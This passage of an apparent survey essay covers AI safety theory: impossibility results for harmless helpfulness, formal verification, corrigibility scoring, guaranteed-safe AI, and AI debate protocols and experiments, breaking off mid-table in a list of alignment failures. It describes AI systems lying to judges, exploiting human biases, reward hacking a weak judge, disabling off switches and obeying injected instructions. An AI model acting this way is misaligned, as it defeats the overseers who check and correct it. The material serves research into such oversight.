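Even an AI that understood everyone's wishes might not know whom it was talking to. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 how to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and asked what to look out for, it listed tactics. Someone who wanted to hurt a coworker could make the same request.

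Mattsson and colleagues study this as a game between a defender and an attacker in which whatever one gains, the other loses. The AI can solve the game, and the players may not be able to. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- *Maximal helpfulness*: in every game, the AI tells the defender enough to work out her best strategy.
- *Non-maximal harmfulness*: in at least one game, the attacker still can't work out his.
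- *No situational awareness*: the AI can't tell the players apart, so both get the same advice.

They assume that the attacker can calculate anything the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations. A small example shows why the conditions conflict. A guard can watch one of two depots each night, and a thief will try to rob one of them. The large depot holds goods worth 3 and the small one holds goods worth 1. The guard's best strategy is to watch the large depot with probability ¾, which makes her expected loss ¾ whichever depot the thief picks. The thief's best strategy is to choose the large depot with a probability q that makes the guard's expected loss the same whichever depot she watches. This means 3q = 1 − q, so q is ¼. With thousands of depots, the hard part is finding out which ones matter. The guard's strategy reveals this, so the thief only has to solve linear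 equations to find the best strategy.

The proof is correct, but its definition of harm is unusual. Under that definition, the advice is maximally harmful if the thief can always work out his best strategy, even if nobody loses anything as a result. A guard who follows the advice loses ¾ on average even if the thief knows the advice. The advice is more likely to hurt guards who never saw it and were relying on the thief to play badly.

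The main theorem is interesting only if the attacker can't find the best strategy himself, since otherwise he doesn't need the AI. That is an odd assumption, because a computer can find the best strategy in these games in polynomial time. Mattsson and colleagues therefore add a version based on an NP-hard problem. A defender divides units of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best strategy depends on whether the units can form two equally strong groups. That can be very hard to work out, but the defender's best strategy uses an equal division whenever one exists, so publishing that strategy reveals whether one does.

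### Choosing what to reveal

Sometimes the AI's advantage is information rather than computing power. In another of their examples, treasure lies in one of two places, and two players each choose where to dig, sharing it if they both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. Telling only the defender where it is raises her share to three quarters, but telling both players still leaves each with half, so public advice doesn't help.

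The AI can do better if it chooses carefully what to reveal. Suppose that on half the days only the defender's choice matters, and on the other half only the attacker's does. If the AI reveals everything, the two gains cancel out. If it gives advice only on the defender's days, she wins three quarters of the time instead of half, and the attacker learns nothing he can use. There is no trade-off in this case, although finding the best information to reveal can be NP-hard.

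An AI's silence can also reveal information. Consider a game where the players' interests partly overlap and half the defenders are strong and half are weak. An attacker who can't tell which is which makes only a minor attack, and the defender scores 2. If a well-meaning AI publicly identifies the strong defenders, the attacker leaves them alone but concludes that the others are weak and launches a major attack on them. The defender's average score falls to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing about any defender.

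The theorem limits helpfulness but doesn't rule out alignment, since an AI can satisfy the other two conditions by giving no advice. Mattsson and colleagues also cite earlier proofs of limits on filtering harmful requests. In both cases, it may be impossible for an AI to help everyone with good intentions and nobody with bad ones if it cannot tell them apart.

The most promising solution is to help the AI tell real victims from attackers. Companies already limit some of their most capable models to approved organisations. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker, such as what the coworker has done so far. But an attacker can invent a story, or behave well for weeks to get one valuable piece of advice. Such checks work only if the AI can verify some of what users tell it, or if the advice isn't worth the trouble of pretending.

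## Systems built so that they can be checked

Most of the impossibility proofs concern what anyone could find out about a finished system. But engineers usually begin by deciding what a system must do, then look for a design that they can prove will do it.

In the book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that developers have to choose one particular AI that they have good reason to expect will be beneficial, and don't have to predict what AIs in general will do. He compared this to building a bridge. An engineer chooses a design that will carry the traffic according to rigorous theory, then builds it, without needing to argue that bridges in general are unlikely to fall.

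Rice's theorem doesn't prevent people from building systems that can be checked, as arithmetic shows. Consider a program that multiplies a by b, but first runs some Turing machine T for a steps and returns an answer that is 1 too high if T has stopped by then. It multiplies correctly for every a and b exactly when T never stops, so no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly. Chips still routinely multiply correctly, because their designers have no reason to include T.

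Testing alone is weaker than proof, even for arithmetic. Intel's first Pentium processors, released in 1993, got about one in nine billion random divisions wrong. Intel's tests missed the fault, which cost the company $475 million. Yudkowsky describes how engineers can instead prove that a chip with 155 million transistors is correct. People choose the intermediate results, a complex program finds a proof of each one, and a simple program checks every step. If the complex program had to work alone, its search would grow exponentially, and people working alone would make mistakes. A proof that the simple program has checked is as reliable with ten billion steps as with ten.

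The reference article *Rice's theorem* describes two ways to build software so that it can be checked. Programmers can attach extra information that proves the program correct, or write the program in a restricted form that makes checking possible. Either way, people run only the programs that pass.

### What a proof costs

In its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, CSER mentions an operating system that researchers had proved correct. The best-known example of such work is seL4, a kernel (the part of an operating system that controls what every other program can access). In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4's C code meets its specification.

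The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof has about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development, or roughly half a working day for each line of C. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code were correct.

AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs take. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked, for each one, for a program and a proof that the program meets it. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for automatic checking, but on only 27% in Lean. These tasks were far smaller than a kernel, so the results don't show how many of the 20 years an AI would save. But an AI doesn't have to be trustworthy to help, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whoever wrote it.

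Even if proofs took less work, a language model would still be harder to check than seL4. The kernel's programmers knew what each line was for, and could use that knowledge to choose which intermediate results to prove. The code that runs a language model is short and could be verified like other software. But the model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights that nobody chose individually, and nobody knows what intermediate results to prove about them.

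### Building an AI from proven parts

Melo and colleagues want developers to build AIs the way engineers build chips. They assume that someone has written a *judge*, a program that takes an input and the AI's output, and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. They ask whether the judge will return "true" for a given AI on every input.

No checking program can correctly predict the behavior of every AI, because an AI could run the program on its own code and then do the opposite of what the program predicted.

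Developers can avoid such cases by starting with a few models and operations that have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. This produces an infinite set of AIs that all have the property. For example, one layer of a neural network always finishes after a fixed amount of arithmetic, so any finite stack of layers does too.

Alignment is harder than halting to preserve when components are combined. One component might look up customers' addresses, and another might post delivery updates on a public website. Each is harmless alone, but together they could publish the addresses. A set of checkable systems can also easily include useless ones, such as an AI that gives the same acceptable answer to every question.

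Melo and colleagues also suggest a filter that works with any model that always halts. The judge checks each output, and the filter replaces any rejected output with a standard acceptable one. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, however the model was trained. The van company could use an untrusted scheduler this way if a small, verified program blocked every command to open a moving van's doors.

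A filter that examines outputs one at a time can miss harm they cause together. For example, it might approve routes that send 50 vans over an old bridge because any one van could cross safely, even though the bridge would collapse under all 50 at once. To prevent this, the filter would have to check all the day's routes together.

### Why the AI has to stop

An AI agent that runs in an open-ended loop may never finish, so a judge waiting for its final output may never get one. Melo and colleagues therefore require every agent to reach a final state, for example with a counter that forces it to stop.

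They want the limit to be practical as well as finite, and suggest something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take two weeks on a supercomputer that performs a billion billion steps a second. They also suggest having only about 32 final states, so that specialists can study each one.

They say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable. This is true if one fixed time limit covers every input, but not if the limit grows with the input. The same is true of the time limits that Fox proposed for moral machines.

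The journal version of the paper, unlike the 2024 preprint by Melo and colleagues, gives a formula for encouraging an AI to stop. The AI's score is its reward minus a penalty that rises over time and eventually exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than a counter because it works only if the AI tries to maximise the score, and whether an AI pursues the objective it was given is the question the paper was written to answer.

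### Whether a trained network can qualify

A trained network can meet the halting requirement, since each pass finishes and developers can limit the number of passes. Showing that it satisfies the judge is much harder, because the exact methods that Melo and colleagues mention, such as testing every possible input, are not feasible for a large language model.

The filter avoids this problem because nobody has to understand the network. But the filter needs a judge, and nobody knows how to write a program that recognises harmful financial advice. Companies therefore train the judge as well as the network. Melo and colleagues consider Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block harmful outputs, the closest existing system to their filter. These classifiers depend on the examples they learned from, so they offer no proof of safety and may fail on new kinds of input.

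A learned system can therefore belong to the proven set if people can write an exact judge for everything it is allowed to do. This is realistic for door commands, but not for open-ended conversation. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls this kind of conflict a tension between safety and generality. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly restate established theorems, report no experiments, and make alignment decidable without solving it.

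### Ranking the off switch above the task

It may be easier to specify that an AI must let people correct it or switch it off, a property called *corrigibility*. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for it. The AI must shut down when asked, never stop people from pressing the switch, never try to get itself switched off, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job.

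Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that an AI can't reliably meet all five by maximising a single unrestricted reward. If every delivery earns a scheduler points and being switched off earns it none, it has a reason to avoid the switch. Nayebi therefore gives the AI five separate scores and weights them so that safety always outweighs the task. Here is an example with weights that satisfy the conditions of the proof:

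| Score | How the AI earns or loses points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting alone or switching itself off | 100 |
| Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, and down to −1 if that changes | 70 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 if any is false | 60 |
| Low impact | 0 if its action leaves a range of other goals as achievable as before, and down to −1 if not | 50 |
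| Task | Between −10 and +10, depending on how well the deliveries go | 1 |

Acting without waiting for approval loses 200 points and can gain at most 190 (120 for truthfulness, 50 for low impact and 20 for the task), so no delivery is valuable enough to justify it. The other weights work similarly. For example, if the smallest side effect that counts scores −0.5, it loses 25 points, more than the 20 the task can gain.

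Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an AI that maximises this total will wait for approval, leave its off switch alone, tell the truth and avoid side effects. The proof is attractive mainly because it doesn't require a complete list of human values.

Having people approve every action requires a great deal of their attention. A company whose scheduler takes 10,000 actions a day would need almost 14 hours a day to approve them all at five seconds each. The approvers must also recognise bad proposals. Nayebi shows that a corrigible AI can still do more harm than good, and rules this out only by assuming that people switch the AI off whenever they should expect its action to be worse than a shutdown.

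### How short-sighted the AI must be

In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi summarises the work for a general audience. A reader objected that an AI with strictly ranked goals might never get past the first goal, because it can almost always make success there slightly more likely. Nayebi replied that the four safety scores concern only the current round, and that waiting fully satisfies the first score. The reader agreed that this works mathematically, but thought the challenge would be getting a real AI to be so short-sighted about safety scores.

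The theorem for many rounds requires the AI to be short-sighted about its task too. The AI multiplies the points from each successive round by a further factor of γ, so a smaller γ makes later rounds count for less. The theorem requires the margin protecting the low-impact score to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total for one round. That margin is less than the low-impact weight, and the total is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. If each round were a day, the scheduler would value tomorrow's deliveries less than a ninth as much as today's.

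Nayebi also allows for errors in the AI's learned scores. The bound on the probability of failure grows only in proportion to those errors, but it includes the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term for each round. With γ below 1/9, this factor exceeds 400 million after ten rounds. For the bound to be useful, the errors would have to be extremely small in every possible situation, including those missing from the training data.

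The one-round result is much stronger, and it supports keeping safety separate from performance instead of combining them in one learned reward. But like the time penalty, it assumes that the AI at least approximately maximises the score its developers wrote.

### Checking a limited number of steps

An attacker could replace the five scores. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every altered AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules of corrigibility. The proof again uses an AI that breaks these rules only if a given program stops.

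A more powerful overseer doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the overseer had an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question about whether an ordinary program halts. AIs with access to the same oracle could run computations that can't be predicted with it, so the problem of judging them all would still be undecidable.

Melo and colleagues recommend using only AIs that are easy to check, but Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves in this way. Nayebi instead suggests checking any AI over a fixed number of steps and repeating the check regularly. This makes the check decidable, because a program can simulate each possible run up to the step limit.

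Nayebi also claims that such a check is fast if it can use randomness, and that a company could prove the result to a regulator without revealing its model's weights. But Nayebi's definition of safety here requires the probability of misbehaviour within the limit to be exactly zero, which is generally hard to check. For example, an AI could assign random values to the 50 variables of a 3-SAT puzzle and disable its off switch if they solve it. If the puzzle has only one solution, the AI misbehaves about once in a million billion runs. A fast check that could always distinguish this probability from zero would also be a fast way to tell whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, which most specialists think is impossible even with randomness.

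Sampling can quickly show that misbehaviour is probably *rare*, as with the company that tests 3,000 random inputs. This guarantee is useful but weaker than the one Nayebi defines. It also covers only the steps in the test, so an AI could pass a test of 10,000 steps and misbehave on the next one. The checker also needs a program that represents both the AI and its environment, which is easy to write for a game but very hard to write for a city.

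### Guaranteed safe AI

Melo and colleagues see their work as support for an earlier proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to build powerful AI only from components with proven safety properties. David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, developed a broader version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
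- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Other people can check this proof.

For the delivery company, the world model would describe vans, roads, weather and pedestrians. The specification might limit the probability of an injury to one in a million per day. An untrusted AI could propose each day's plan with a proof that the plan stays within the limit, and the company would use a simple backup plan whenever the proof failed. Nobody would have to verify the network that produced the plan, which avoids the NP-hardness of checking networks, although a proof about the plan may still be hard to find.

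Critics say that the world model and the specification are the hard parts. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its conclusions about the physical world are only as reliable as the model and the measurements fed into it. If the company's model omits children who run into the road after a ball, the plan may be dangerous even with a flawless proof.

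Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to predict what will happen, as long as it allows for everything that might. It could allow for a child stepping out from behind any parked car. This works if vans can simply slow down. But if the model allows for too much, the verifier will reject every useful plan. The problem is worse for an AI that talks to people, because nobody has a model of how millions of people will react to what they read, so a cautious model would have to allow for almost any reaction to almost any sentence.

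The specification can also be wrong even if the model is right. In his chapter, Yudkowsky calls building the wrong thing a *philosophical failure*, and building a system that doesn't work as its builders expected a *technical failure*. Proofs mainly prevent technical failures. They are most useful where people can state the requirement precisely and know the relevant physics well, as with chips, door locks and some aircraft controls. For a general assistant, nobody yet has a specification or a world model good enough to make a proof reassuring.

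### Whether an aligned superintelligence must exist

Some people answer the impossibility claims with a proof that an aligned superintelligence exists among all possible programs, even if nobody can find it. The argument, which readers have debated on LessWrong, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a group of wise people could achieve a good outcome by responding well to whatever happened.
2. In a limited time, they could receive only a finite number of different messages and observations.
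3. A table could therefore list every possible history of observations, with the group's response to each.
4. A program that looks up its responses in this table would act exactly as the group would, and achieve the same outcome.

The argument is correct if the group's observations and responses can be recorded in finite detail. It refutes the claim that no program could behave well. But the program in step 4 is only as capable as the people it copies, so another argument is needed to show that a far more capable program could also be aligned.

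One reply is that a superintelligence would be better than people at everything, including restraint, so it could choose to do nothing harmful. This shows that great ability doesn't make harm unavoidable, but not that developers can build an AI that would make this choice. An AI that avoided harm by doing nothing would also be of no use to them.

The table is also useless as a design. If the group could receive any message of 1,000 characters from a 30-character alphabet, the table would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ rows for the first message alone. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A much shorter program might behave the same way, since human brains choose their responses with far less storage, but the argument gives no method for finding one. Even with unlimited storage, someone would have to know the right response to put in each row.

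Developers could know that an aligned AI is possible without knowing how to find one. Chess is finite, so each player has a perfect strategy, but nobody knows what it is. An aligned AI would also be hard to recognize, because an AI with a hidden fault may look just like a good one in every test. One way to tell them apart is to design a system together with a proof of its correctness, but developers would have to do this for systems much more general than any they have verified so far. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought the problem was more likely to be solvable but not solved in time than to be beyond human ability.

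## Checking a stronger system through debate

Developers can't exactly specify most of what people ask a general assistant to do, so they have to judge its work instead, including work they couldn't do themselves. One proposal is to have an equally capable AI argue against the assistant's answers in front of a person.

Suppose an AI, Alice, gives a dispatcher a tour of 30 cities and claims that no tour is shorter. The dispatcher can add up distances but can't search for tours. Another AI, Bob, earns a reward for proving Alice wrong. If he produces a tour that is 5 km shorter, the dispatcher adds up both and Alice loses. If Bob can find any shorter tour that exists, Alice can win only by giving the shortest one, so the dispatcher gets the answer to an NP-hard problem just by adding up distances. If Bob might miss a shorter tour, his silence shows only that he didn't find one.

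### Interactive proofs

Complexity theorists had already studied interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful party that it doesn't trust. For example, a colour-blind dispatcher has two keys that look the same to her, and a driver claims that one is red and the other green. She hides the keys behind her back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the keys were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So if he is right 20 times in a row, she can be almost certain that the colours differ.

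Adi Shamir published a proof in 1992 that a polynomial-time checker can verify the answer to any question in PSPACE by questioning a single party with unlimited computing power. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that such methods need an exact mathematical definition of the task. Shamir's result does not always hold when the task involves consulting a black box, something that answers questions but whose workings nobody can write down. Human judgement is a black box in this sense. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-AI protocols for some tasks that involve a black box, but most of the research uses two competing AIs.

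### What two perfect debaters can settle

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person judges which AI said the most useful true things. If the question is where to go on holiday, one AI, Alice, might suggest Alaska, and the other, Bob, might suggest Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate is short because it follows one line of argument and leaves out everything the two sides don't contest.

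This can save an enormous amount of checking. Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many routes through 20 cities are within a budget. About 120 million billion routes start at the depot, counting each direction separately. Alice breaks her total down by the first stop, which gives 19 numbers, and the dispatcher checks that they add up. If the total is wrong, at least one of the 19 numbers is wrong too, and Bob points to one that is. Alice then breaks that number down by the second stop, and so on. After 18 rounds a single route is left, and the dispatcher measures it to see whether Alice counted it correctly. The dispatcher has read fewer than 200 numbers. Irving and colleagues describe a similar debate about how many prime numbers there are below some limit.

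They prove that the method extends to every question in PSPACE. Any question in PSPACE can be restated as whether the first player can always win a certain game, one with a polynomial number of moves and a winner that is quick to calculate. The debaters play the game and the judge calculates who won. If both play perfectly, the side that was right at the start wins. A judge who could only check the answers of a single, unopposed AI would be limited to questions in NP.

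"Perfectly" means that each debater finds the best move however much computation it takes. Bob has to know the right number to point to a wrong one, and counting routes can take exponential time. The judge must also always get the final check right. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", and don't expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE.

Perfect debaters would need very little of the judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If an answer comes from a circuit with a million logic gates, Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits for the gate's number and three more for the gate's two inputs and its output.

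### Limiting the honest side's work

A real debater can't do exponential work, so a lie that takes exponential time to refute would usually succeed. The 2023 paper therefore requires the honest side to win with polynomial work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice writes out all her reasoning, Bob points to one step, and a person judges that step. If the reasoning has T steps, the honest side's work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgements stays constant.

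The theorem assumes a person with enough time could check the whole record step by step, so it doesn't cover reasoning that nobody could follow. It also assumes the debaters can predict how people would judge each step. It allows cross-examination, in which separate copies of a debater answer questions without communicating. This makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

People don't always agree, so one version treats each judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three quarters of raters would agree. If Bob disputes this, raters look at that study alone, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction. This version also assumes that if every judgement's probability shifts a little, the final answer's probability shifts by at most K times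 as much. The number of human judgements grows with K². Even if K is 1, the published protocol checks Alice's prediction to within 1/600 and requires roughly ten million ratings of the disputed step. The proof needed only a fixed number of ratings, so a better protocol may need far fewer, but even a fixed number can be too many to collect in practice.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Alice would have less to write if she could summarise her argument and expand only the parts that Bob disputes, but a dishonest Alice could exploit this. Suppose she claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of the ten claims is false. He would have to factor the number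 to find out which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick a true claim and lose. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after such arguments had come up in experiments.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) make Alice do the searching. Bob only estimates the probability that each of her claims is true. Alice must pick a claim and say whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how wrong he was. If one of ten claims is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim in the same way, he is off by about one point, so she gets almost no reward for an argument whose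 flaw nobody can find.

This rule also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. To be sure of winning, she must be able to answer every part of her argument correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. Suppose she claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, her conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. If she relies instead on 100 steps that must all be right, a 1% doubt about each could make the conclusion certain to be wrong. In the paper's terms, the first argument has a sensitivity of 4 and the second a sensitivity of 100.

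An honest Bob can win on average even if Alice's argument is unstable, though he needs more computing power than she does. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts she divides a claim into. With ten parts, this factor is about a billion, so the method is practical only if she uses a few parts at a time. The paper concludes that Alice will answer nearly all questions correctly if training leads to an equilibrium in which she does as well as she can against Bob's best replies, but it doesn't show that training will reach one.

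The first preprint's definition of stability made the main theorem false. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they joined as co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### A limit on debates about delicate arguments

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol. Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. Otherwise he chooses one part of the argument at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

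Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her claim, when most don't. She must have misdescribed at least 17 of the 66, so if Bob picks one of them at random, he has a better than one in four chance of picking a misdescribed study. If her account of each study rests on 99 pieces of evidence in the same way, and each of those on 99 more, there are 970,299 items at the bottom. One debate has about a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false item, so about 190 debates, each with one human judgement, would catch her 95% of the time. But if she says that 50 of the 99 studies support her, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50, so the protocol lets him reject such an argument.

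Here honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does, and the guarantee holds for each question rather than on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can only ask people for judgements can do much better. The number of judgements must grow at least in proportion to the product of the levels' sensitivities, which is 4 × 4 × 4 in the example.

Many safety claims are hard to check through debate because a single exception makes them false. "The scheduler never sends a van past a school at speed" is false if there is one exception in a billion cases. Alice could repeatedly divide the cases into halves, but each division has a sensitivity of 2, so 30 divisions have a combined sensitivity of about a billion. If Bob has no idea where the exception is, debate saves no work over checking every case. Debate works better for conclusions supported by overlapping evidence,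 such as the claim that at least two of five independent safeguards would stop the van.

### Experiments with human and model judges

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Then two AI players, who could see the whole picture, argued for different digits by revealing three pixels each. The judge picked the honest player 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance. The players couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, which made the judge's job easier than it would be in most arguments.

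Later results were mixed. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, and helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters could. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge missing information rather than from helping the judge evaluate work that is too hard for them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who were not experts in the subjects debated. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, whether true or false,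 accuracy did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy was highest with weighted voting among several judges, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Single judges finished only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. They had started below 50%, partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but their statistical test gives no evidence that this rise was more than chance.

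Weaker AI judges gained little from debate in most set-ups. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. One model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, a copy of that model criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table compares this setup with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones.

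| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in the judge's score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The judges in the first three rows approved fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from one independent criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairs of models, so they treat their explanation as a hypothesis.

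Developers could also use debate to train a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems by earning rewards from a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its real performance fell. When a critic argued against its solutions, the judge stayed reliable throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. But the paper warns that, without limits on the model and the critic, the critic may learn to fool the judge instead.

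Human judges can be fooled too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater in some debates exploited a common bias in human thinking. Among judges who weren't looking for inconsistencies in the stories, 119 of 188 sided with that debater, compared with only two of the eight who were looking for them. The second result is encouraging, but eight people are far too few to rely on.

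### Whether judging is easier than producing

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central. This claim reflects a wider belief that judging work is easier than producing it, which would mean people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Some writers support the belief by citing P and NP, since a travelling salesman tour within a length limit is easy to check but may be hard to find.

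*The Future of Facts* (2026), for instance, says that producing a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems, and bases this on P versus NP. But nobody has proved that P and NP differ, and even a proof that they are equal would not make checking as hard as solving in practice. Sorting a million numbers takes about twenty times as many comparisons as checking that they are in order, though both tasks are in P. That difference would matter a great deal to a supervisor with limited time.

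*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that anyone with a checker can produce a solution by trying candidates until one passes, so the difference between checking and producing is the computation needed for the search. P versus NP is the question of whether a search can always be avoided when checking is fast *and exact*. But for a poem or a business plan, the checker is only somebody's rough opinion of quality.

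P versus NP is about problems whose solutions are easy to check, while the dispute about AI is over which work is easy to check. A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't make it easier to tell whether financial advice is sound. Some work is harder to judge than to produce. For example, adding a secret password to a scheduler takes a minute, but an outside tester may never find the password. Alice's argument about the prime number was also easier to make than to judge, because dividing the factors into ranges took her no effort.

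The evidence also varies by field. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three leading models mark their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when solving the problems. The comparison slightly favours marking, because a guess of "right" or "wrong" will often be correct. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are easy to run, accurate and impossible to game exist only where there are formal rules, such as in proofs, running programs and games. Elsewhere, it says, human raters and AI judges fail once a model has had enough training to please them. In the mathematics experiment, this failure happened quickly without a critic, but the critic delayed or prevented it.

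Somebody also has to write the standard for judging the work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that this is a form of producing, since judging means applying a standard to a finished answer. The company that forgot to list speed near schools made its mistake while writing the standard, and better judging against the same list wouldn't have revealed it.

### What debate leaves out

Debate can't make an undecidable question decidable. If Alice claims that an AI will stay loyal forever, Bob can win by showing when it will act against its owners, but if he can't show this, that doesn't prove Alice right. Alice can settle the question with a proof, but no method finds a proof for every loyal AI.

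The theorems also treat the judge's opinion as the truth. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens if people judge some questions wrongly. Debate can help a dispatcher who cares about children but has forgotten about the school, because Bob can win by reminding her. If she doesn't care about children, he gains nothing by mentioning the school, and the winning schedule will send vans past it fast. Debate between two AIs that understand her perfectly would only make the schedule fit her wishes more closely.

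Finally, a debate covers a particular answer or plan, but an AI can also act when nobody is debating. In the 2023 proposal, people judge debates only during training. Once the system is in use, its owners trust Alice's output unless Bob objects. Alice and Bob may be copies of one model, and this safeguard works only if Bob still raises objections when no judge is there to reward him.

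## What experiments and deployed systems show

No theorem shows that Bob will keep objecting once the judge has gone, or that a commercial AI will behave in use as it did in training, so developers have to find out by testing and monitoring. Their results can't confirm or refute proofs about every possible AI, but they show how much effort it takes to fix particular faults in particular systems, which is what "tractability" ordinarily means.

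### Automated repair of ten known failures

In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described an attempt to hand this repair work to AI. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and its research agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. They worked on ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
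|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandons a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it privately knows to be false |
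| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
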